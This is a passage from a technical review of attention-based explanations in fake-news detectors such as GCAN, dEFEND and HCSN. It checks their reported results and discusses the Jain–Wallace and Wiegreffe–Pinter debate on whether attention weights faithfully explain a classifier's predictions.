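Lu and Li used two collections of labelled tweets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, and kept only the tweets labelled "true" or "fake". This left 742 tweets (370 fake) from Twitter15 and 412 (207 fake) from Twitter16, averaging about 13 words and 300 retweets each. The collections contain no user profiles, so Lu and Li fetched them from Twitter by user ID. Follower counts and similar features therefore describe the accounts when the profiles were fetched, perhaps years after the retweets. Lu and Li trained on a random 70% of the tweets, tested on the rest, and averaged the results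 over 20 such splits.

Lu and Li report an accuracy for GCAN of 0.877 on Twitter15 and 0.908 on Twitter16, but these figures are inconsistent with the precision and recall they report. On Twitter16, a precision of 0.759 and a recall of 0.763 imply an accuracy of about 0.76, because the two classes are almost equal in size. The same calculation for Twitter15 gives about 0.83. The F1 scores are a safer basis for comparison, and GCAN's are still the highest in the study on both datasets.

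Lu and Li also ran dEFEND on these tweets, using user profiles in place of the comments it was designed for. *Hierarchical Co-Attention Selection Network for Interpretable Fake News Detection* (Ge, Hao and colleagues, 2022) later tested dEFEND on the same two collections with real comments, about 13 per tweet in Twitter15 and 10 in Twitter16. The table gives both results, along with those for GCAN without its graph and for SVM-TS, an older linear classifier.

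| Classifier | Run by | F1, Twitter15 | F1, Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCAN | Lu and Li | 0.825 | 0.759 |
| GCAN without the graph | Lu and Li | 0.794 | 0.675 |
| SVM-TS | Lu and Li | 0.519 | 0.692 |
| dEFEND with profiles | Lu and Li | 0.654 | 0.631 |
| dEFEND with comments | Ge and colleagues | 0.845 | 0.741 |

With comments, dEFEND scored slightly above GCAN on Twitter15 and slightly below it on Twitter16. The two studies split the data differently, so these small gaps mean little. But dEFEND's rise from 0.654 without comments to 0.845 with them is large, which suggests that much of GCAN's advantage came from testing dEFEND without its usual input. The comparison without comments is still useful for tweets that have none.

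The comparison also covers only label prediction. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* points out that GCAN outperformed dEFEND on this task, but that nobody had compared their explanations. dEFEND's sentence ranking would often be uninformative on tweets anyway, because a 13-word post is usually a single sentence, and a softmax over one sentence gives it a weight of 1 whatever it contains.

### What the displayed weights leave out

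Lu and Li take their explanations only from the window block, leaving out the graph block because people can't readily interpret the features it uses. Those features are hard to interpret because each retweeter's graph vector already contains parts of all the other profiles. In the extreme case where all 40 profiles have the same proportions, every link has the same strength and the graph layers give every retweeter almost the same vector. A high weight on one of these vectors would be weak evidence about the retweeter it nominally belongs to.

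GCAN's graph block affects the label even though the explanation leaves it out. Without the graph, GCAN's F1 on Twitter16 fell from 0.759 to 0.675, below the 0.692 of SVM-TS, a simpler classifier. The graph therefore accounts for GCAN's whole lead over SVM-TS on that dataset, but none of the displayed weights reflect it. Although this is only an average effect, it is a reason to take the omission seriously.

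The omission also affects the map of words, because each word has two weights. Suppose "breaking" has a weight of 0.40 in the window block and 0.05 in the graph block, while "ebola" has 0.05 and 0.40. The map will show "breaking" in large type and "ebola" in small type, even though the graph block reverses their weights. Similarly, a retweeter with a low displayed weight can still affect the label through the graph or through $h$, which gives every position in the sequence an equal share.

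Even within the window block, each weight covers three consecutive retweeters rather than one. GCAN uses 40 retweeters, which makes 38 overlapping windows. If the window with the highest weight contains a week-old account and two established journalists, the convolution may have responded to the new account or to three retweets in quick succession, and the weight alone wouldn't show which. Lu and Li don't explain how they converted window weights into weights for individual users. They could have added up the weights of the windows that contain each user, but the first and last retweeters appear in one window each, while most others appear in three. Even if all windows had equal weights, most users would then look three times as important as the first and last.

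If a tweet has more than 40 retweeters, GCAN uses the first 40, which is about one in seven of the retweeters for an average story. If it has fewer, GCAN resamples the list until it has 40 entries, so each person in a list of 20 fills two places on average. A person's importance is then spread over the copies, and a leave-one-out test would need to delete every copy of that person. If the resampling is random, a window can also contain people who never retweeted one after another.

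dEFEND's score splits exactly into signed contributions, but GCAN's generally doesn't, because its last layer includes a function that replaces negative scores with zero. Once the score for a label has reached zero, removing a retweeter who lowers it further changes nothing.

### Highlighted words and suspicious users

Lu and Li selected two test tweets and displayed their words as clouds, with font size showing attention weight. One, labelled fake, reports that a Kansas patient at risk for Ebola is in strict isolation, and its prominent words are "breaking" and "strict". The other, labelled true, passes on a news report that Mike Brown had no criminal record, and its prominent words are "confirmed" and "irrelevant". Lu and Li connect these words with earlier findings that fake news uses dramatic language and real news uses words related to confirmation and fact-checking.

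The connection is loose. In the second tweet, the poster uses "irrelevant" to dismiss the news, which has nothing to do with fact-checking. In the first, the vector at "strict" already includes information from "patient at risk for ebola", so its weight may have little to do with the word itself. Accurate alerts also begin with "breaking". Lu and Li could have deleted the word and run GCAN again, but they report no such test.

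The GCAN paper shows the retweeter weights for three fake and three true stories, chosen at random, as heat maps running from the earliest retweet to the latest. It concludes that anyone judging a story should first examine its early retweeters, but it also suggests that the evidence in a fake story may be evenly distributed along the sequence. Six stories are too few to choose between these readings. GCAN reached about 90% accuracy with only ten retweeters, so the other 30 seem to add little on average, and the later weights may matter little.

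GCAN's last example is a table of highlighted users for one story. These users tend to have unverified accounts, short account histories, short self-descriptions and short paths to the original poster. The table can't show that these traits are suspicious without the same figures for the other retweeters. If 95% of all retweeters were unverified, three retweeters chosen at random would all be unverified 86% of the time. A short path may also mean only that someone retweeted early. A highlighted account may even have pushed the classifier towards the label "true".

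Lu and Li also write that the suspicious users focus on the words "breaking" and "pipeline", but GCAN has no information about which words any retweeter noticed. Its affinity matrix contains learned matches between words and groups of profiles. The model reduces these to one weight per word for all the retweeters together, so the weights aren't specific to the suspicious accounts.

*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2020 survey by Kotonya and Toni, classifies ten explainable systems by the form of their explanations. Six use attention weights, including GCAN and dEFEND, two use logical rules, and two generate summaries. The survey also distinguishes interpretability, which gives people a mechanism for analysing a model's decisions, from explainability, which gives them a rationale. It uses attention weights as an example of an interpretation that people without technical expertise may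 not understand.

The survey then checks the systems against eight desirable properties. GCAN has two of them, because it presents its explanation in the context of the input and keeps it short. None of the ten systems offers causal explanations by the survey's strict standard, which requires a full causal model. Without such a model, a developer could still delete a word to see whether the label changes. The survey also records only whether a design addresses a property, not how well. A word cloud can therefore be credited with brevity even if its largest word had no effect on the label.

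### Later detectors and their case studies

Several later detectors kept this general design. The papers on GCAN, the pyramidal network, Dual-CAN and Ge and colleagues' detector also repeat dEFEND's faulty loss formula.

Khan, Alturki and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Detection of Fake News on Social Media Using Pyramidal Co-Attention Network*, replaced dEFEND's GRUs with recurrent units that process the input at several scales. They displayed the sentences and comments with the highest weights and, like Shu and colleagues, evaluated them by agreement with ClaimBuster and by crowd workers' opinions on 50 fake articles. Workers preferred the new detector's comments to dEFEND's in 122 of 150 votes, but these votes measure only plausibility. Khan and colleagues also removed whole components of the model to measure their effect on accuracy, but they report no test that removed a highly weighted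 comment.

Their ratings also need some caution, because the mean NDCG and Precision@5 scores for the two older detectors are identical to those that Shu and colleagues published in 2019. New workers would be unlikely to reproduce all four scores to two decimal places, so the figures may come from the earlier study. If they do, different workers rated the old and new lists, which could account for part of the difference. The printed equations also join the sentence and comment representations and apply a softmax to the result, without an affinity matrix, so it is hard to tell which number determines a comment's rank.

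Mamyrbayev, Turysbek and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, returned to highlighting words in tweets and the users who retweeted them. Their example is almost identical to GCAN's, with the words "breaking" and "pipeline" and the same four traits of suspicious users. Since both detectors use the same tweet collections, the match adds little independent evidence. GRACE's algorithm also selects the highlighted users partly by attention between vectors from the retweet graph, the kind of feature that Lu and Li considered too hard to interpret. Removing the entire co-attention layer lowered accuracy on Twitter15 from 89.53% to 87.12%, but Mamyrbayev and colleagues report no test on individual words or users. They also report accuracy on Twitter16 inconsistently, as 92.50% in the text and 79.11% in the table.

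*EMIF* makes a stronger claim about co-attention, describing its layer as finding semantic conflicts between an article and its comments. But the layer computes the usual affinity scores, which don't separate disagreement from agreement.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced Dual-CAN in *Entity-Aware Dual Co-Attention Network for Fake News Detection*. It adds background knowledge by retrieving Wikipedia descriptions of the people, organisations and other entities it finds in an article. One co-attention block pairs the article's sentences with these descriptions, and another pairs them with comments. Yang and colleagues tested it on celebrity stories from GossipCop and on CoAID, a collection of true and false items about COVID-19.

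The paper presents heat maps of the weights by sentence position, together with a few examples, as explanations. The first sentence of an entity description tends to have a high weight, which the paper attributes to the fact that this sentence usually defines the entity. Among comments, the weight is highest in the middle of the list, and the paper suggests that replies exposing a story as fake tend to come after some discussion. Both are reasonable guesses about why a position might be useful. But a heat map by position doesn't show what the sentences contained or how they affected the label, so it can't support the paper's conclusion that the weights "do reflect the important parts of the input".

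The examples are less persuasive when the weights are compared with an equal share among real sentences. In one CoAID item, a sentence describing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a weight of 0.182, which Yang and colleagues compare with an average of 0.05. That average is one divided by the model's 20 slots for description sentences. But CoAID has about 2.6 descriptions per item, and the model uses at most four sentences from each, so an average item fills at most 10 or 11 slots. If the model gives the empty slots little weight, an equal share for each real sentence would be about 0.1, and 0.182 is less than twice that. A matching sentence in the article has a weight of 0.33, compared with an equal share of 0.25 across the four slots.

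Another highlighted description is of Getty Images, which supplies stock photographs. The article warns that hydroxychloroquine lacks good evidence as a COVID-19 treatment, and that sentence begins with "getty images", apparently left over from a photo credit. A description of a photo agency can't help anyone check a claim about a drug, although Yang and colleagues conclude that their model behaves as if it were fact-checking. The description could help a classifier recognise articles from professional publishers, which is the same kind of shortcut as relying on a by-line. The description's weight of 0.119 is compatible with that possibility, and deleting the photo credit would be a simple way to test it.

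Yang and colleagues replaced whole inputs with padding, but they report no test that removed only the highly weighted sentences. On GossipCop, F1 was 0.947 with entity descriptions and 0.912 without them. On CoAID, the source of both examples above, it was 0.884 with them and 0.887 without. The descriptions brought no overall benefit on CoAID by this measure, though they may still have affected individual items. Yang and colleagues say that the article is the main source of the prediction on that dataset.

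### A test that changed the input

The detector by Ge and colleagues, known as HCSN, differs from the others in a way that matters for explanation. Instead of mixing all the comments in different proportions, it selects some of them and passes only those to the layers that compute the label. To select a comment, it adds random noise $g_i$ to the logarithm of each comment's score $l_i$ and takes the highest total:

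$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(\log l_i + g_i)$$

When the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, this procedure selects each comment with a probability equal to the weight a softmax would have given it. A comment with a softmax weight of 0.3, for example, has a 30% chance of being selected in each draw. The model repeats the draw to obtain several comments.

This ties HCSN's displayed comments more closely to the label. A comment that the model leaves out can't contribute to the final vector, whereas in dEFEND a long list of comments with tiny weights can together outweigh the top five. If the post is a single sentence, each comment's score depends only on how well it matches that sentence, so deleting an unselected comment doesn't change the label as long as the model still selects the same ones. A selected comment may still have little effect on the label. Ge and colleagues don't say whether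 they turn off the noise after training. If they leave it on, running the same post twice could produce two different explanations and perhaps two different labels.

Ge and colleagues then tested the explanation by altering the input. In their example, a fake post claimed that people were enraged because Starbucks's red cups "aren't christmasy enough", and HCSN selected five of its 12 comments. They deleted those five comments or replaced them with random comments from other posts, and recorded the model's output, where values above 0.5 mean "false". Both changes altered the output, and the replacements lowered it. In a second experiment, they deleted, masked or replaced the ten words with the highest attention weights in the post, in the comments and in both together. Deleting or masking the words lowered the output sharply. They conclude that these words are the reasons for the decision.

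This is a faithfulness test of the kind that dEFEND lacked, but it is far from enough to support their conclusion. It covers one post, and they describe no control that removed unselected comments or words with low weights. The replacement comments also came from other posts and were off-topic, so the output may have fallen as much because the input was strange as because the original comments were gone. Replacing the selected comments with five of the seven that HCSN did not select would have kept the discussion on topic.

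The word test on the post is weaker still. The post has about 12 tokens, including two placeholders for links, so deleting ten leaves two. Almost any classifier would change its output after losing that much text. Deleting ten random tokens as a control wouldn't help either, because any two sets of ten tokens from 12 share at least eight. Deleting one or two words at a time would have better tested whether the words with the most attention affect the output most.

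## Jain and Wallace on different weights with the same prediction

Deleting words or comments changes the text as well as the attention weights, so either could change the output. In two of their three experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the text the same and changed only the weights. Their models classified film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, newsgroup posts, news articles and hospital notes. Other models answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. None of the datasets has labels for false content. The closest dataset is AG News, where the model sorts news articles into world and business.

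Jain and Wallace argue that faithful attention weights should meet two conditions. They should rank the words of a text in roughly the same order as other measures of importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the new weights explain it as well as the old ones did. Jain and Wallace found that models with recurrent encoders did not consistently meet either condition, and concluded that standard attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations.

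### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out

The first premise needs a number for how well two rankings agree, and Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of items and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ are in opposite orders, among $n$ items without ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. A tau of 0.37 means the rankings agree on 68.5% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%.

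For each text, the researchers computed the size of the gradient for every word, holding the attention weights fixed, and the word's leave-one-out importance. They measured the latter by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the label probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

With two labels, this equals the change in the probability of either one. Neither importance measure keeps the sign of the effect.

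The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network similar to dEFEND's GRUs. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also used an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's embedding separately, so no word's vector holds information about its neighbours. The table gives the mean tau between the attention weights and each measure, with one figure per label.

| Data | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
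|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (negative / positive) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball / hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News (world / business) | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes (no / yes) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |

On the newsgroup posts, the recurrent model's attention weights are almost uncorrelated with the size of the words' gradients. The IMDB correlations are higher, and nearly all of them are statistically significant, but in long texts even a weak correlation can be significant. In a review of average length for IMDB (179 words), a tau of about 0.10 is significant at the 5% level.

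The gap between the two encoders follows largely from the mathematics. With the weights fixed, the derivative of the output $\hat{y}$ with respect to word $t$ is

$$\text{averaging: } \sigma'\,\alpha_t\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} \qquad\qquad \text{recurrent: } \sigma' \sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the output function. In the averaging model, a word's own attention weight is a factor in its gradient, so some agreement is built in. In the recurrent model, word $t$ affects the vectors at every position, and its gradient depends on all the weights. Jain and Wallace likewise suspect that the trouble comes from computing attention on vectors that mix many words and then displaying the weights over single words.

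Jain and Wallace report that the averaging encoder classified texts about as accurately as the recurrent one, so a developer who wants readable weights may lose little accuracy by using it. But it ignores word order, which could cause errors when a claim depends on who did what to whom.

### Shuffling the weights

In the second experiment, the researchers kept the text and all its vectors but randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words. They then computed the model's new output and measured its total variation distance from the original output. They repeated this 100 times for each text and took the median distance.

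The weights in the invented three-sentence article, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, can be arranged in only six orders. The probability of "false" ranges from 0.41 to 0.87 across these orders, and the median change from the original 0.67 is 0.17. The weights matter a good deal in this example because the three sentences affect the score so differently.

Jain and Wallace found many texts where shuffling the attention weights hardly changed the output, including texts where one word had a very large weight. The model gives nearly the same output when that weight falls on another word, even though a reader would naturally take the original word as the explanation. One possible reason is that the vectors of a recurrent encoder are often very similar to each other and act more like summaries of the whole text, as Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) note in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*. In the extreme case,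 $\theta \cdot h_t$ is the same at every position, so any set of weights gives the same score, and the attention map shows only where the model picked up information that was available everywhere.

Shuffling moves all the weights at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. Serrano and Smith later addressed this by setting weights to zero in order of size.

### Searching for the most different weights

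In their third experiment, Jain and Wallace looked for what they call adversarial attention, weights that differ as much as possible from the model's own but give almost the same output. They allowed a total variation distance between the outputs of at most 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers.

They measured the difference between two sets of weights, $\alpha$ and $\tilde{\alpha}$, by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set with their average $m = (\alpha + \tilde{\alpha})/2$:

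$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde{\alpha}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \tilde{\alpha}_i \ln\frac{\tilde{\alpha}_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when no item has any weight in both sets. An optimisation program adjusted several sets of weights at once to make them differ from the original and from each other, with a penalty whenever the output changed by more than a fixed limit. The result for each text is the largest divergence from the original among the sets that stayed within that limit.

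In the three-sentence article, the values of $\theta \cdot h_i$ are 0.1, 3.0 and −1.0, and the original score is 0.71. Weights of 0, 0.428 and 0.572 give the same score, so the probability of "false" is still 0.67. The sentence in dark red now has no weight, and the divergence is 0.34. Sentence 2 now raises the score more and sentence 3 lowers it more, and the two changes cancel.

It is unsurprising that alternative weights exist, because the label depends on a single score and a text of 179 words has 178 weights that can vary freely, so many combinations give the same result. The distance between the alternative and original weights is more informative. Jain and Wallace found divergences close to the maximum of 0.69 for many texts. On an AG News story about General Motors and DaimlerChrysler developing hybrid cars together, the new weights changed the output by only 0.006.

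Jain and Wallace's main example is a film review whose writer wonders after 15 minutes whether to leave the theatre or go to sleep, and later says "what a waste of time". The model outputs 0.01, a confident negative. Its attention map highlights "waste", which looks like an excellent explanation. The adversarial weights highlight "was" instead, but the output is still 0.01. For the same review, shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006, and the tau between attention and gradients was 0.29.

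Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, but that doesn't follow for a recurrent encoder. Both uses of "was" come before "waste" in the review, so the right-to-left half of the encoder has already processed "waste" when it reaches them, and the vectors there may contain information from it. The model could therefore be relying on "waste" under both sets of weights. The example shows convincingly that the highlighted position needn't be where the evidence is, but finding out whether "waste" mattered would require deleting it and running the model again. The paper doesn't report that result for this review.

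The limit of 0.01 is also much looser for confident predictions. If the original output is 0.01, anything from 0 to 0.02 passes, which allows any score (the value before the output function) below about −3.9. If the output is 0.67, the score has to stay between about 0.67 and 0.76. A false-content classifier that is nearly certain about most articles could look insensitive to its attention weights partly because its probabilities barely change even when its scores do. Comparing scores instead of probabilities would avoid this.

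### When changed weights change the prediction

Hospital notes about diabetes were the exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that strongly indicate diabetes. When those words lose their weight, the predicted probability of diabetes drops. Notes for patients without diabetes contain no such words, and for them the search again found very different weights that gave the same output.

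When one word is decisive, its attention weight can't change much without changing the prediction. Suppose the decisive word has a $\theta \cdot h$ of 8 and a weight of 0.6, and all the other words have a $\theta \cdot h$ of −2. The score is 4 and the probability is 0.98. If almost all of the decisive word's weight moves to another word, the score falls to about −2 and the probability to 0.12. To keep the output within 0.01 of the original, the decisive word must keep a weight between about 0.55 and 0.68. No other word can take its place, so the attention map is a fair guide to which word the prediction depends on.

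A false-content classifier that relied on a website's name in the by-line might behave like this too. Its attention weights would then be most trustworthy when it was using a crude shortcut, which an editor would want to know about. Its weights could still be uninformative on articles it labels true, if nothing in particular marks an article as true. These are guesses based on results from medical text, and only a test on false-content data could confirm them.

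The diabetes results also raise a problem for the correlation experiment. The positive cases are the one clear example where changing the weights changes the prediction, but their mean tau between attention and gradients is 0.38, almost the same as the 0.37 for film reviews. Tau compares how the two measures rank each pair of words, and the notes average 1,858 words, which makes about 1.7 million pairs. If five words decide the label, only about 0.5% of the pairs include any of them, so tau would barely rise even if attention ranked those five words perfectly.

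### What the experiments leave out

Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leave-one-out are not the ground truth, and that how strong a correlation should be is subjective. They also accept that the adversarial weights might be very unlikely under the attention layer, so the model might never produce them by itself. They tested only a few common kinds of attention. They conclude, more mildly than their title suggests, that attention's ability to explain predictions is "at best, questionable", especially with a complex encoder.

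For detectors such as dEFEND and GCAN, the most important limit is that Jain and Wallace excluded co-attention, in which two inputs attend to each other. The closest model they tested classifies whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. It uses the hypothesis to set weights on the words of the premise, but sets none on the hypothesis itself. The mean tau for that model was between 0.36 and 0.42 with gradients, depending on the label, and 0.43 or 0.44 with leave-one-out.

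If a researcher shuffled only the sentence weights in dEFEND, the comment summary $\hat{c}$ would stay intact and might be enough to keep the label the same. A small change in output would then mean something different than it did for a single film review, which has no comment summary.

The contrast between encoders is more useful for these detectors. dEFEND runs a recurrent network across its sentences but not across its comments, so its sentences resemble the words in the recurrent model and its comments resemble the words in the averaging model. By analogy, the comment weights should match the comments' importance more closely than the sentence weights match the sentences' importance. But comments also influence the sentence weights through the affinity matrix, which neither model has, so the analogy could easily fail.

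### Is agreement a fair standard?

Jain and Wallace anticipated the objection that tau counts unimportant words as much as important ones. Most words in a text hardly matter, and their order in any ranking is close to random. Jukić and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two explanations give nearly all the importance to "great" but rank the other six words in opposite orders. Six pairs agree and 15 disagree, so tau is −0.43, even though any reader would say the explanations match. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores instead of their order, is 0.99.

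Jain and Wallace answer this objection with two comparisons. Noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, but on average that correlation was higher than the correlation of either measure with attention, by 0.2 or more. Attention also correlated much better with leave-one-out in the averaging model than in the recurrent model, by about 0.375 on average, although the texts had just as many unimportant words. They take this as evidence that noise alone can't explain the low correlations. That seems right, but it doesn't show how well the measures agree on the few words that a reader would notice in a map. Jain and Wallace admit that agreement might be strong for those words only.

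When comparing only the top few words, it is hard to choose how many. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that a low number can leave out important words, while a high one raises agreement artificially. Two lists of ten words picked at random from a 19-word sentence would share about five. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) chooses the number for each text based on the distribution of scores, and finds that this makes some methods agree more. Another option, from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), is to compare rankings only on items that the user selects. An editor could select only the sentences that make factual claims.

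In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) reject agreement with other explanation methods as a test of attention. They ask why attention should have to agree with those methods if the methods don't agree with each other. Their motivating example is a moderator who must decide whether a model was right to remove a post as misinformation, but their experiments use film reviews, sentence pairs and pairs of questions from Quora.

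They compared attention with five newer methods. LIME masks some of the words in different versions of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along the path from a blank input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. Grad-SHAP, a variant of Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT, estimate each word's share of the prediction. The table averages their tau values for the recurrent model, leaving out comparisons between a method and its own variant.

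| Data | Input | Attention with the five methods | The five methods with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | One text | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| SST-2 film reviews | One text | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Two texts | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Quora question pairs | Two texts | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Two texts | 0.27 | 0.22 |

For single texts, these figures support Jain and Wallace more than they undermine them, because the other methods agree fairly well with each other and less well with attention. For pairs of texts, the objection is much stronger. On SNLI, attention agrees with the five methods slightly better than they agree with each other, so it would be arbitrary to reject only attention. SNLI was also the only dataset where, in Jain and Wallace's results, leave-one-out didn't agree more with gradients than with attention. An article and its comments are also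 a pair of texts, so these results are a reason to be wary of judging a co-attention map by its agreement with another method, even though these models computed attention on each text separately, without co-attention.

However, the single-text figures are less reliable than they look. On film reviews, with the same kind of recurrent model, Neely and colleagues found a tau of 0.73 between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, while Jukić and colleagues found 0.28. The studies used different word embeddings and different selections of reviews. If choices like these can change agreement that much, a tau of 0.22 for attention is hard to interpret without results from other methods on the same trained model. Agreement also varies by task. In text summarisation, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that attention and DeepLIFT agreed more than any other pair of methods on one dataset. Their Spearman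 correlation, another measure of how closely rankings agree, was 0.64.

Jukić and colleagues hold that a trained model can have only one ranking of importance for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues think several rankings may be equally faithful, because each captures only a narrow part of the model's behaviour. The second view fits the definitions better, since a model can be sensitive to a slight change in a word but not to its removal, or the reverse.

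The advice from Neely, Schouten and colleagues is less convincing. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier version of their study, recommended rigorous diagnostic tests instead of agreement. The 2022 version recommends that people check whether explanations match human intuition, possibly alongside such tests. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, a match with intuition shows only plausibility.

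None of this affects the shuffling or the search for different weights, because those experiments compare the weights only with the model's own output, not with a second method. The usual reply is that a prediction can have more than one explanation, and *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter for this caution. Jain and Wallace had already considered this possibility and answered that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them. Otherwise, a writer who corrects the one highlighted sentence may find that the classifier still labels the article false.

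## Wiegreffe and Pinter on tests that keep the model whole

Jain and Wallace changed a model's attention weights one text at a time and left the rest of the model as it was. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that no trained model had produced those weights, and that a prediction can have more than one explanation. They do find Jain and Wallace's correlation experiment convincing, and so accept that attention agrees poorly with gradients and leave-one-out importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter's own four tests used film reviews, newsgroup posts, news articles and hospital notes, so the results apply to false-content classifiers only by analogy.

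### Weights come from a scoring function

An attention layer applies one scoring function to every sentence in every text, and training adjusts that function together with the rest of the model. In the invented three-sentence article, sentence 1 could lose all its weight without changing the probability. To get close to such weights, the scoring function would have to score sentence 1 far below the other two. It would then also give low scores to similar sentences in other articles, which might change some of those articles' labels. Jain and Wallace's search avoided this problem because it treated each text separately.

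The number of possible outputs matters too. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights changed the output much more when the model answered questions about CNN articles, which have many possible answers. Most false-content classifiers have two labels, so it should be easy to find very different weights that give the same output, and finding some would prove little.

In their survey *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) quote a stronger version of the objection from Ju and colleagues (2021), who argue that altering the weights is meaningless because the resulting model "cannot even be regarded as a trained model". This goes too far, because deleting a sentence also creates a situation that may never have come up in training, and the result can still be informative. If shuffling the weights on a film review leaves the output at 0.01, then where the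 weights fell made almost no difference for those vectors.

The objection that attention weights have no meaning apart from the rest of the model also counts against attention maps. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk about the exchange, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) repeat Jain's original reply. He agreed that researchers should study the whole attention model and not the map, but asked why, in that case, they show maps for a handful of examples. Grimsley and colleagues (2020), whom Bibal and colleagues cite, argue that nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model, and conclude that the weights alone cannot be a causal explanation. A developer who uses this objection to defend attention can hardly present the weights alone as the reason for a label.

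### Must an explanation be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Whether that answers Jain and Wallace depends on what an explanation is supposed to do.

Under one definition, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take from Cynthia Rudin and Mark Riedl, an explanation is a plausible reconstruction of a decision, like the story people tell to justify something they have already done. A second explanation then doesn't make the first one worthless, and only people can judge how good either one is. Under this definition, the crowd workers' ratings of dEFEND's comments would be the right kind of evidence. But dEFEND's public version presented the highlighted comments to visitors as support for the detection result, which is a claim about the classifier and needs a stricter definition.

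Jain and Wallace wanted an explanation to show which words were responsible for the prediction. Although their title makes it easy to miss, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that uniqueness is a well-defined requirement for that kind of explanation. If a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, they write, then analysing its attention doesn't reveal how it gets from input to output.

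Uniqueness still seems the wrong requirement, even for a faithful explanation. If an article makes the same false claim in two sentences, either of which is enough for the label, a map that highlights only one is incomplete but accurate about the classifier. In the three-sentence article, sentence 1 has two thirds of the weight but contributes less than a tenth of the score, so that map would be a poor explanation even if no other weights gave the same output. According to Jain and Wiegreffe, Jain replied to the uniqueness argument that a prediction can have several valid causes, but that attention may not tell us which one the model used.

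### Equal weights

The first of the four tests checks whether a model needs its attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version of each classifier with equal attention weights and compared its F1 score with that of the ordinary version.

| Data | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia type in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
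| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and drop the newsgroup posts and AG News from their later tests. They keep SST as a borderline case, although its gap of 0.009 is hardly larger than the newsgroups' 0.008.

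Wiegreffe and Pinter take the small gaps to mean that very different weights on these two datasets are no evidence against attention. But a developer could still print an attention map for the AG News classifier, and readers would take the highlighted words as its reasons. The result gives those readers further cause to distrust the map. Excluding the two datasets also removes the dataset whose texts most resemble the articles that false-content classifiers label.

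A sentence can still matter when the classifier doesn't need its attention layer. In the three-sentence article, equal weights give a score of 0.70, compared with 0.71 for the model's own weights, so the probability of "false" stays at 0.67. Removing sentence 2 still flips the label, because the two remaining sentences then average −0.45.

Several detectors, such as GRACE, lose accuracy without co-attention, so they are reasonable candidates for further tests. But as with dEFEND's ablation, an average loss doesn't show whether the attention map for a particular article explains its label. Removing a layer is also a bigger change than keeping it and making its weights equal, as Lu and colleagues did in their model for answering questions about pictures.

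Detectors with two inputs complicate the test further. If an article's sentences and its comments both indicate the label, equal weights on the sentences may not hurt performance because the comments compensate, and the reverse may also hold. A researcher would have to try equal weights on each input separately and then on both together.

### Eight random seeds

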